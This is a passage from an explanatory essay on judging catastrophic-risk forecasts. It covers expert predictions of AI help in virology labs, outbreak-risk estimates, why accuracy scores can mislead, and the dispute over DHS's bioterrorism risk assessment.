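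The errors on AI also went in opposite directions. In the institute's earlier study, people had underestimated how soon models would match virologists on a written test, while here they overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory. A planner can't correct for both by raising or lowering every expert estimate, because the correction depends on the step being estimated.

Predicting one step more accurately may be of little help in estimating the overall risk. The 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far from the full group's 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their estimates moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some of that agreement may be imitation.

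Waiting for outbreaks would reveal little about the yearly risk. Fifty years without such an epidemic would be only mild evidence that the risk is 0.3% a year rather than 1.5%, because the chance of seeing none in that time is 86% at the lower rate and still 47% at the higher. High accuracy can also mislead. Brown and Cox cite a US military project to predict political crises, in which crude models came close to the target of 80% accuracy mostly by assuming that whatever was happening would continue. Such models miss every new conflict. Similarly, a forecaster who predicted no AI catastrophe each year would be right every year until one happened.

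Outsiders can also check how an organisation responds to criticism. In its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report*, DHS promised to adopt every credible and substantiated recommendation. It had already said that its 2008 assessment included several of them and that it would study other models of attackers. Parnell and colleagues replied that the 2008 changes would not alter their verdict. The committee had also suggested having people play the terrorists, to see whether they would choose the attacks that the assessment ranked highly. This would test the ranking, though the committee warned that such exercises reveal weaknesses without showing which defence is worth more.

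The most useful check in the dispute, which got little attention, was a simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside its event tree. DHS reported that it confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. Both methods could still be wrong in the same way, especially if they relied on the same experts. But comparing them shows which parts of the ranking hold under both methods, and a planner could then direct the next round of research at the 20% to 25% that don't. An AI developer could test its list of pathways with a second method too, without waiting for anything to go wrong.
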